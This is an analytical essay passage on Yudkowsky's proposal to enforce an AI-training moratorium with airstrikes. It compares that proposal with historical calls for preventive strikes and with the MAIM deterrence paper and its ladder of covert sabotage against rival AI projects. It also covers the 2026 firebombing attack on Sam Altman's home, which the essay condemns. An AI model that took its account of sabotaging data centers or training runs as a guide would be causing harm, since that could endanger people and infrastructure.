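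titotal doubted that such threats would work and asked readers to reverse the roles. Suppose China's president, Xi Jinping, gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or he would bomb the data centers of Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent. The figure is a guess, but the reasons for it are good. Washington would suspect a bluff, and would fear that giving in once would invite more demands from China and from everyone else. It would probably speed up its AI research, neglect safety and hide its data centers. Hidden sites lower r and careless research raises q, so a failed threat would leave the coalition worse off than silence.

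RobertM answered that this was the wrong comparison. A blackmailer who gets what he wants comes back for more, whereas the coalition would want only that no data center be able to carry out the prohibited training. He thought officials in a world that had already adopted such a treaty would be more likely to understand that this was not ordinary power politics. Daniel_Eth added that threats would come only after polite requests, diplomacy and sanctions. These replies meet the objection about endless demands fairly well, but they do not address what a coalition should do if a nuclear power keeps building despite the requests and sanctions.

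Henry Shue, a philosopher at Oxford, has a further worry about a state announcing that it may strike first. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005), he starts from a world in which states generally do not attack first. Each can wait because its rivals are probably waiting too. Once a state announces that it will attack first, its enemies have a reason to attack before it does, which gives it another reason to attack them. The economist Thomas Schelling had described this spiral during the Cold War.

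Shue allows that the spiral does not arise with opponents who would attack no matter what, such as some terrorists. He also thinks much depends on who has reason to be afraid. If a government names its targets precisely and hits nobody else, everyone else can relax. This supports Yudkowsky's preference for clarity, since countries can see from a published limit on compute how to stay safe. But a country that intended to exceed the limit would still have reason to fear an attack, and if it had nuclear weapons, it could put them on alert or strike the coalition's bases first. MIRI's loose standard of "credible evidence" would also frighten some countries that had obeyed the limit.

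### What divides people who agree about the danger

People who agree that q is high can still reach opposite conclusions about a strike if they disagree about whether it would work. At a q of 50 percent, a strike with an even chance of preventing the catastrophe would pass the test even if it were almost certain to start the nuclear war in the example. But if r fell to 5 percent because the builders had a second cluster or a copy of the model elsewhere, any chance of war above 10 percent would outweigh the benefit.

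People can also disagree about nuclear-armed countries. On April 1, 2023, titotal answered RobertM by comparing two treaties that are identical except that one includes a policy of bombing data centers in nuclear powers. That policy would matter only if a nuclear power started building and every other measure had failed. UriKatz, another commenter, argued that a treaty could rule out nuclear war over AI under any circumstances and still be enforced in plenty of other ways. Yudkowsky, however, argues that one large holdout could defeat the moratorium. Both sides may be right, in which case no treaty can safely stop a determined nuclear power.

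Some of the remaining disagreement is about what governments would believe. titotal accepted that a strike clause might work, even between nuclear powers, if an AI from a cluster the size of the one used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had already killed millions of people. Both governments would then see large clusters as worse than nuclear weapons, and a threat to destroy one would be credible. Yudkowsky doubts that humanity would survive its first such disaster, so he wants argument alone to convince governments of the danger, though in 2023 he did not expect that it would.

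## How calls for strikes by officials and analysts have been received

Yudkowsky's defenders complain of a double standard. Officials and security analysts have proposed bombing other countries' weapons programs since 1945, and critics usually call them hawks. Critics called Yudkowsky an extremist when he proposed bombing data centers. A harsher reaction to a harsher proposal would not be a double standard, so testing the complaint requires comparing the proposals as well as the reactions.

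### Russell and the Soviet bomb

Between 1945 and 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell repeatedly argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war. On nuclear weapons, he is best remembered for campaigning against them. In October 1945, in the British magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a confederation that would control all atomic weapons and invite the Soviet Union to join. He thought war would be justified if Moscow still refused after time to reflect. A year later, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he wanted Britain and the United States to press for an international government even at the risk of war. By December 1947 he was urging countries that favored international control of atomic energy to form an alliance and press Moscow to accept such control.

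Most of the reaction to Russell followed a talk he gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. He set out three possibilities: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war after it did, and submission. The newspaper *Reynolds News* reported that he had called for an atomic war. Russell wrote to *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war and had said only that the democracies should be ready to use force if necessary and should make this clear to Moscow. Yudkowsky defended himself in much the same way in 2023.

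The episode did Russell's standing little harm. The BBC broadcast the first Reith Lectures, which he gave, from December 1948. King George VI awarded him the Order of Merit in 1949, and he won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1950. He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. He said he had expected the Soviet government to give way, but that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. Scholars still disagree about whether he wanted a war in 1948 or only a threat he was prepared to carry out.

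### A missile in North Korea and enrichment plants in Iran

William Perry, President Clinton's former secretary of defense, and Ashton Carter, who had served under Perry, proposed a much smaller attack in June 2006, when North Korea was preparing to test a long-range missile, the Taepodong-2. In a *Washington Post* article headlined "If Necessary, Strike and Destroy," they urged the United States to announce that it would destroy the missile on its launch pad if preparations continued. A submarine could do it with a conventional cruise missile. They acknowledged the risks but thought North Korea would be unlikely to start a war that would end its regime. They made their case again in TIME in July.

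Critics objected to the policy without attacking the authors' characters. Charles Pritchard, a former American envoy for talks with North Korea, responded in the *Post* under the headline "No, Don't Blow It Up." Vice President Dick Cheney, a hawk, remarked that a country that fires one shot at another had better be ready to fire more. The Bush administration chose diplomacy, and North Korea launched the missile in July. In 2015 the Senate confirmed Carter as secretary of defense by 93 votes to 5.

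John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, went further in the *New York Times* in March 2015, when the United States and other powers were close to an outline agreement on Iran's nuclear program. "To Stop Iran's Bomb, Bomb Iran" argued that negotiation would fail and that only military action like Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria could succeed. Bolton wanted to destroy Iran's main nuclear facilities and also to support the Iranian opposition in order to change the government. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid an attacker to seek a change of government.

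Bolton was already known as a hawk, and many opponents of the article called him a warmonger. When President Trump chose him as national security adviser in 2018, the *Times* editorial board responded with "Yes, John Bolton Really Is That Dangerous," but he still got the job. A former official who proposes a strike can therefore expect fierce criticism without losing his place in public life, so the complaint of a double standard overstates his privilege.

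### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The closest comparison with the TIME essay is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI.

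*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that built a superintelligence could overpower every other state if it kept control of it, and would endanger everybody if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, so they need not agree about which outcome is more likely. The argument therefore appeals to governments that care only about their own power, whereas Yudkowsky has to persuade them that everyone would die.

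The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. A nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate afterward, but a state practicing MAIM has to wreck the rival's project before it succeeds, so the threat is of denial more than punishment. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post that presents the argument, describes states that "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects." "Preventively" is more accurate than the "preemptive" language of Yudkowsky and MIRI.

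Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly hostile steps:

1. A state spies on its rival's AI projects to learn how far they have come.
2. It degrades training runs covertly, through hackers or people working inside the company.
3. It attacks data centers, or the power plants that supply them, with open cyberattacks.
4. If those fail, it may bomb the data centers.
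5. It may threaten wider hostilities if the rival still continues.

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to keep force limited. A government that knows what its rivals will do next can back down before the bombing starts. The paper also recommends that states build large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of their AI work to avoid false alarms. It argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the strategic position of the AI powers, because sabotaging a large project is relatively easy.

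TIME also published this argument, in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, two years after publishing Yudkowsky. The article called a country on the verge of superintelligence "a national security emergency for its rivals," who might threaten sabotage to avoid losing power.

### What critics of MAIM said

Most published criticism concerned whether the scheme would work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, broke the argument into three claims leading to two conclusions and reviewed the grounds for them. Treating it this way helps, because deterrence needs several things to go right together. Suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time, a 70 percent chance of deciding to act, and a 60 percent chance of success if it does act. These figures are only illustrative. The chance that it stops the project is then

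0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 34 percent.

A government that valued superintelligence highly might accept those odds and go ahead.

In a 2025 article for the magazine *AI Frontiers*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals cannot reliably observe each other's progress toward superintelligence. Counting chips can mislead them if better algorithms let a small project advance quickly, and a wrong reading could provoke an attack on a harmless project. David Abecassis of MIRI supported deterrence, but thought the line that was supposed to trigger sabotage was too vague and too close to the point of no return. He wanted earlier and clearer limits, which MIRI later included in its draft treaty.

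Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted the analogy between MAIM and nuclear mutual assured destruction. Mutual assured destruction keeps the peace without anyone using the weapons, whereas MAIM may require an attack. The state attacked would still have its nuclear weapons and could retaliate for the loss of a data center as it would for any other bombing.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to critics in September 2025. They most wanted to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and improve faster than people can follow. They argued that it would need many chips and would be hard to hide from determined spies, and that deterrence has often worked with imprecise limits. This reasonably answers the demand for perfect clarity, but it is less reassuring about false alarms.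 Even if a state knows its rival is watching for signs of such a project, it cannot be sure which ordinary research the rival will mistake for one.

Other critics questioned whether rivals would need to attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level across many kinds of tasks, would leave an enemy defenseless. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still did not disable Ukrainian society, and an AGI could not reliably reach computers physically disconnected from outside networks. If that is right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, which would weaken the case for a dangerous strike. But the argument is about attacks by AGI, so it would not reassure someone who fears a system far beyond human ability.

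In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. A country gains less by attacking first when its target can absorb the attack and carry on. Under MAIM, by contrast, data centers have to stay vulnerable for the threat of sabotage to work. A government could also reassure its rivals by showing restraint in how it used advanced AI, unless they thought it was bent on domination.

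None of these critics accuses Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang of extremism; they treat the three as strategists whose plan may fail. An online discussion of the paper may help explain why. A participant who had worked in Washington policy could not understand why people concerned about AI avoided mentioning military action. Among his colleagues, the gaffe would be to call something a major security threat and then rule out using the military. Another participant replied that people had told him Yudkowsky's remark about force was among the worst things anyone had done for AI policy, and had cited the mockery it attracted.

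A third commentator thought Yudkowsky could have written his essay better for a national security audience by including an escalation ladder and a way to track chips. MIRI's later draft treaty includes both.

One commenter praised the candor of *Superintelligence Strategy* but complained that it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable. Readers can take its passage on bombing as a forecast, so its authors do not have to defend it as a demand. Yudkowsky, by contrast, made an explicit demand when he told governments to "be willing to destroy" a data center.

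### The study that recommended an exercise

A second test came in August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. CNAS is a Washington think tank with close ties to the Democratic foreign policy establishment. *Superpowers and AGI* assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and examines how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

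In one of the study's nine recommendations, Stokes urges American policymakers to hold a "scenario exercise" on the circumstances in which the United States might step in to keep China from building AGI, and on the means it might use. Others include creating diplomatic channels with China, developing ways to track progress toward AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The executive summary also warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict, and says that whoever builds AGI will not automatically dominate the world.

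Stokes discusses bombing as one of the options such an exercise would examine. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he writes that a state that had fallen behind might try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls the final option, "destroying things with missiles and bombs," the "most dangerous." He includes preventive strikes before China has AGI, and warns that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed.

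In September he said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He said earlier policymakers had learned the science of nuclear weapons and then based policy on it.

Stokes called for contingency planning. He did not recommend a strike, and an exercise might conclude that every strike would be a disaster. But he wanted agencies to prepare the grounds on which a president could order one, and such planning can make an option easier to choose. Critics can fairly object to that without saying that he called for war.

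Many summaries nevertheless presented the exercise as a proposal. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), did so and described the recommendation as widely criticized as reckless. The OECD does not present the entry as its official view. *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German technology site WinFuture, has a headline that translates as "Crazy proposal: USA should bomb China's AGI data centers." Stokes's work was exaggerated despite a Washington job title, much as the 2023 Vice article had made Yudkowsky's proposal harsher than it was.

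The strongest language came from *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, whose editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." The editorial also referred to "the most extreme voices" in the United States and complained that mainstream American media had largely ignored them. Berger's definition of terrorism would not cover a government's strike, let alone a study discussing one. But the editorial shows how a strike clause looks to the country that would be struck, and it noted that some of CNAS's founders had gone on to shape official policy toward China.

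William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centers because of what they might do would be "the height of recklessness." TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Futurism had been friendlier to Yudkowsky three years earlier, but this time it objected that AGI "remains a fantasy," according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

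CNAS has also published more cautious views. CNAS (2025) listed military preemption among the current proposals for dealing with AGI and urged humility, because nobody knew whether AGI was possible or what it would do. Stokes and Remler (2026) argued for talks with China on military AI, which could lower the risk of a US-China war. People in Washington who discuss strikes often also support diplomacy, as did Yudkowsky.

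### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | Target | Purpose | Authority claimed | What the author wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1945–48 | Soviet Union | International control of atomic weapons | An international body | A threat of war, and war if it failed |
| Carter and Perry, 2006 | One missile on its pad | Stopping a test | American security | A warning, then a strike |
| Bolton, 2015 | Iran's nuclear sites | Preventing a bomb, changing the government | American and allied security | A prompt attack |
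| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Any rogue data center | Stopping large training runs everywhere | A multinational agreement | Readiness to strike, including outsiders |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | A rival's AI project | Preventing dominance or loss of control | Each state's security | Credible threats of sabotage |
| CNAS, 2026 | China's AGI data centers | Keeping China from AGI | American security | A planning exercise |

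Yudkowsky's proposal compares well legally with most of the others. He wanted governments to agree on a rule and apply it to themselves, while Carter, Perry and Bolton called for one country to attack another on its own judgment. The strikes those three proposed had no Security Council authorization, so the charge of supporting unlawful force applies to them as well.

TechRadar's question about whether China could bomb American data centers also does not apply to Yudkowsky's rule, because his moratorium would cover American clusters too. Stokes, by contrast, was considering how the United States might keep a rival from getting AGI.

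Yudkowsky's proposal carried a greater risk of catastrophe than Carter and Perry's. They wanted to destroy a single missile, whereas he proposed an indefinite policy toward every country and accepted some risk of a nuclear exchange. Stokes treated the same risk as a reason for caution. Only Russell was comparably willing to accept it, and that was before the Soviet Union could have retaliated with atomic weapons.

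The evidence of danger also differed, since satellites could photograph North Korea's missile, while the danger from AI was still a prediction, as Vice had objected. Officials usually propose strikes against dangers that the public already recognizes, so people who seem to defer to their rank may partly be agreeing with them about the danger.

The proposer's rank probably matters too, but its effect cannot be separated from other differences between these cases. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out two years after the TIME essay, when more people took the dangers of AI seriously. It also used the language of deterrence, did not ask companies to stop building AI, and was co-written by a former Google chief executive. Any of these could explain the calmer reception. A better test would be to give two groups of readers the same proposal, attributed to a defense official for one group and to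 an AI theorist for the other.

The comparison does support a narrower complaint about consistency. Critics who consider all talk of bombing data centers extremist have to include Schmidt and Wang. Anyone who accepts it as a legitimate subject for strategists has to explain why it is illegitimate for Yudkowsky. They could point to his certainty, the scale of what he would risk, or the effect on unstable readers that Solana feared. Such a reader in California could drive to a data center but not to a North Korean launch pad. Those would be real differences, but his lack of a government title would not.

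### What the public might accept

Whether a view is fringe can be judged against public opinion as well as opinion in Washington. Surveys show wide public support for limits on AI. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, and the question concerned development, not how to respond to a country that goes ahead.

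Surveys about nuclear programs are more informative about public support for force. In 2010, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans and Britons whether they would support striking a country close to building nuclear weapons. About half of the Americans and a third of the Britons supported a strike if the country was not a democracy. If it was a democracy, support was lower by about 11 percentage points in the United States and 13 in Britain. The public seems to share the bias against autocracies that Fuhrmann and Kreps found in governments' decisions to attack.

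Support for strikes can also be weaker when they are real rather than hypothetical. In a *Washington Post* poll shortly before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, 25 percent of Americans supported such strikes, 45 percent opposed them, and the rest were unsure. A CNN poll just afterward found that 56 percent disapproved. By then, bombing Iran's nuclear sites had been a respectable idea in Washington for well over a decade.

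These figures do not transfer directly to AI. Respondents would need to know whether the target country had signed the treaty, whether it had nuclear weapons, whether sanctions had failed, and roughly how likely the data center was to cause a catastrophe. Some people who support a treaty when a pollster mentions only safety might reject it on learning about Article XII, and reading about the alternatives might lead some who dislike bombing to accept it as a last resort.

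### What governments were discussing

MIRI wants the American and Chinese governments to enforce an AI treaty jointly. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes. Before the September meeting in Washington, Stokes said the best outcome to expect was that both sides would find the talks constructive. The United States afterward announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. One government could use such a channel to ask the other about a suspicious project, but that is several steps short of a shared limit on training, and even further from an agreement to enforce that limit by bombing.

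### Acceptance and justification

A policy that officials and leading strategists discuss openly is hard to call fringe among them, but it may still be wrong. In October 2002 the House voted 296 to 133, and the Senate 77 to 23, to authorize the invasion of Iraq. Those majorities made the war a mainstream position in Congress, but they had no bearing on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

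Russell was a very eminent advocate, but he was wrong about the choices available. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the West neither submitted nor fought an atomic war. His fear was not foolish, though, because the West came close to war in 1962.

Carter and Perry's case is harder to judge. The missile they wanted to destroy failed about forty seconds after launch in July 2006, so a strike would have risked a war to prevent a failed test, though they could not have known that beforehand. North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, and nobody can say whether a cruise missile strike eleven years earlier would have deterred the country or made it work faster.

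## The line between state enforcement and private violence

Yudkowsky told his critics that every law and treaty is backed by force, and he thought honest writers should admit it. People who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape.

Yudkowsky credited this view to George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Orwell complained in 1946 that governments bombed defenseless villages and called it "pacification." Yudkowsky learned from him that euphemisms let a brutal policy win support without anyone having to justify the harm it does. From Heinlein he took the idea that unarmed citizens are not morally better than the armed police and soldiers who defend them. He thought his critics were punishing him for being frank, even though his frankness had made it easier for them to argue that the treaty was not worth the harm it would do.

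Yudkowsky also argued that "violence," in ordinary speech, usually means unlawful force. People who say they oppose violence don't normally mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that governments should abolish taxes. His example was a city councilor who enforces zoning rules that block new housing. Yudkowsky thinks such rules are wrong and admits that force ultimately backs them, but he argued that someone who shot the councilor could not excuse himself by saying the councilor had been violent first. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong. He allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who raided a federal arsenal in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

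The comparison with police work holds up better for arrests than for airstrikes. Most of the strikes that MIRI's draft allows would be illegal without authorization from the Security Council, so its supporters cannot defend those strikes as lawful force. They can still point to an important difference between such strikes and private violence. Unlike a person with a firebomb, a government that declares a policy has to explain it to legislators, allies and enemies, any of whom may object before the bombing starts.

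### Consent, delegation and careless readers

The comparison with domestic law is also weaker when applied to countries that never joined the treaty, as Yudkowsky partly conceded. He could answer that few citizens ever agreed to their country's laws either. But citizens can usually vote, sue or appeal, while engineers at a data center in a country outside the treaty would have no say in the coalition's decisions. The coalition would be enforcing its rules outside its own territory, like a town that sends its police to demolish a house in the next town.

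Yudkowsky could still appeal to self-defense, since people whom the cluster might kill do not need its builders' consent to stop it. But that argument would apply equally without a treaty, and it depends on the danger being real.

Other critics think people who ask a government to kill still share responsibility for the killing. One online commenter wrote that a person shot by a police officer is no less dead because the shooting was legal. She would refuse to bomb a data center herself even with her government's permission, so she would not ask her country to do it for her. She nevertheless sympathized with Yudkowsky for being blunt, since anyone who wants such a treaty to work is supporting violent enforcement if diplomacy fails.

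She is right that people can share responsibility for a bombing that somebody else carries out. A columnist who campaigns for a war shares some blame if the war turns out to be unjust. Yudkowsky has to accept this, because he adopted Heinlein's idea that people who eat meat should be willing to slaughter a chicken. But a campaigner for war differs from an assassin because officials can examine the campaigner's evidence and refuse, as they usually do when the proposal is to bomb a nuclear power.

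Yudkowsky addressed governments, and no private citizen can order an airstrike. The hardest objection to answer is that a frightened reader might still remember that data centers are worth destroying and forget that governments were supposed to do it. Solana had worried about such a reader in 2023. Yudkowsky thought his critics were adding to this danger, and wrote that calling a treaty proposal violence "may even encourage actual terrorism." Someone who hears that a famous thinker has endorsed violence may take it as permission, even if the thinker did not endorse it.

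### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, a man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, the same morning. *Criminal Complaint* (2026), by the FBI agent Villalobos, alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses Altman owns. The Molotov cocktail set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Security staff put the fire out and nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026).

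Villalobos writes that Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m. and struck the glass doors with a chair. According to security guards, he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on him. He appears to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college.

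Villalobos describes the document as having three parts. In one, "Your Last Warning," Moreno-Gama wrote that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, and listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. He explained that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes," he must lead by example. Another discusses "our impending extinction" and the risk AI poses to humanity. The last is a letter to Altman in case he survived, advising him to take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself.

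San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, alleging that he tried to kill both Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life, according to *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax. Federal prosecutors brought separate charges over the attempted destruction of property and an unregistered "firearm," a term that includes incendiary devices under federal law. Some news reports called this a gun, but Villalobos doesn't mention one.

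The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. If the allegations are true, the attack would also meet Berger's definition of terrorism.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, blaming "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm." Ward also said that Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. She had earlier called the case "a property crime, at best," according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. Jenkins rejected that description and called the attack targeted.

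By the hearing on July 8, Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. Ward said the defense was not seeking diversion at that point. She also said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported that the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. The judge at such a hearing decides only whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

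### Who blamed whom

Altman posted a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping it would evoke empathy. He wrote that the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* that week might have contributed to the attack. He also wanted everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the attack the same day or soon after. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Moreno-Gama had joined the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, a group that organizes protests for a halt to AI development, about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation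 and harassment and said that he had no role in the organization. According to the group, he had posted 34 messages on the server, and none explicitly called for violence, although it had flagged one as "ambiguous."

Yudkowsky has made many statements against violence over the years, and he responded with another. A commenter summarized his claim as saying that terrorism is worse than nonviolence at achieving political goals. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also wrote about the subject at length. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites both men and defends the emphasis on whether violence works. He writes that nearly everybody already agrees violence is immoral, so its failure is less obvious and needs more explanation.

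Several people in the industry and the government blamed the attack on warnings of extinction. NonZero Newsletter collected some of their remarks. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, said of the "Doomers" that spreading such ideas has consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The investor Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack the "predictable endpoint of an ideology" and described Moreno-Gama as a PauseAI member, which the group disputes.

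Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, made a more careful case. She read some of Moreno-Gama's Discord posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped a long process of radicalization. She told Fortune (2026) that nobody should be surprised if constant predictions of imminent extinction drive someone to extremes. She acknowledged that Holly Elmore of PauseAI, one of the activists she criticized, had never advocated violence. Elmore said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages.

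### What is known about influence

There is good evidence that Moreno-Gama feared extinction. It includes the document and his earlier posts. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes posts in which he called AI development "a race to the grave" and later wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." His alias on the PauseAI server was "Butlerian Jihadist," after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

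There is much less evidence that the TIME essay influenced him. Villalobos does not mention Yudkowsky, a treaty or airstrikes, though she included only what she needed to justify an arrest. She describes the document as being about extinction and the people who run AI companies. Its author wanted individuals to kill other individuals, which Yudkowsky had never proposed. Even if a trial showed what Moreno-Gama had read, it could not show what he would have done without reading it. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, illness may explain the attack better than anything he read.

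Critics who blame the attack on fear of extinction are making a broader charge than critics of the airstrike passage. If that fear caused the attack, a scientist who warned of extinction but never mentioned bombs would share the blame. Lehane's complaint about ideas with consequences would then also apply to his employer, Altman, who signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

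Writers are still responsible for how they put things. If a million people read a warning and one in a million is unstable enough to respond with violence, the author should expect one attack, though nobody could say which reader will commit it. The warning can still be worth publishing if the danger is real, since silence can also do harm. But the author can repeat that violence by individuals is wrong, avoid presenting particular people as murderers, and watch for followers who are becoming desperate. A person quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer similarly refused to blame the AI safety community but urged it to keep working to prevent radicalization.

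### The Shapira–Alioto debate

The 2023 argument about Yudkowsky's wording resumed within days of the attack. Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction and hosts *Doom Debates*, invited anyone to argue that people like him had called for violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer who had worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted, intending to argue that the TIME passage was violent rhetoric that had helped create the situation.

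In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira published the debate with a summary of his own position. He does not call for lawless violence, but he supports violence as a last resort if someone egregiously violates a policy that governments have established. He considers this "standard for any governance proposal." Shapira accepted the word "violence" for enforcement, a usage Yudkowsky had called hysteria. Both men support the same policy, so part of the dispute is about vocabulary.

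The two debaters agreed on much. Alioto said it made no sense to hold Shapira culpable for other people's crimes, and that he was there to understand Shapira, not to blame him. Someone can consistently think that a passage contributed to a dangerous atmosphere and that its defenders are innocent of the attack, but they still have to show that the passage contributed.

Their sharpest disagreement was over what Yudkowsky had proposed. Shapira described airstrikes against "a violator of the international democratically voted on treaty." Alioto replied that Shapira was misstating Yudkowsky's position, and the two then argued about the lack of any exemption for non-signatories. The TIME text supports Alioto, because Yudkowsky wrote of a country outside the agreement and did not make the threat depend on a vote. Shapira was defending a milder proposal, closer to ordinary law enforcement.

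The effect of a United Nations vote for the treaty would depend on which UN body voted. Shapira's phrase "democratically voted" best fits the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. But the Assembly can only recommend a treaty, and a country that refused it would be bound only if the Security Council acted.

Another exchange concerned whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of naming airstrikes. The softer phrase would not have made a frightened reader picture a burning building, and it would have made it harder for Vice to write about nuclear war. A magazine essay also can't serve as the deterrent, because governments would have to issue the warning, and they could be specific then.

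But "strong deterrent" could mean a tariff. Readers who supported one might later discover that they had endorsed a bombing campaign. Orwell objected to this kind of concealment. MIRI's draft treaty takes a middle course. It uses the euphemism "Protective Actions," but Article XII states that these include military action to destroy AI hardware. In TIME, Yudkowsky could still have named the strikes while adding a sentence to rule out violence by individuals. That would have been just as candid and given careless readers less excuse to misread him.

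Alioto and Shapira also discussed the astronomer Carl Sagan as a model for winning "in the arena of ideas." In the 1980s, Sagan helped persuade the public that a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the earth. Such persuasion is compatible with enforcement, since a treaty's supporters must first convince governments to sign it. Those governments would still have to decide what to do about a country that remained unconvinced.

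### From near-certain extinction to private violence

Shapira's last question was whether a high estimate of the risk implies support for violence. Some critics think it does. In their view, people who predict extinction but renounce violence are either insincere or haven't accepted what their beliefs imply. They argue that if a company is about to kill eight billion people, one murder that stopped it would do much less harm. An online commenter made the argument in terms of expected value, writing that for someone nearly certain of doom, anything that prevents or slows it is worth pursuing.

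The argument leaves out whether the attack would prevent anything. As with an airstrike, the expected benefit is the chance of catastrophe, times the chance of preventing it, times the number of lives at stake:

q × r × L.

If r is zero, the product is zero even when q is 100 percent. An AI company whose chief executive dies appoints another and still has its engineers, chips and models. Its competitors also remain. An attack could even make r negative by turning the public against the people who want a treaty.

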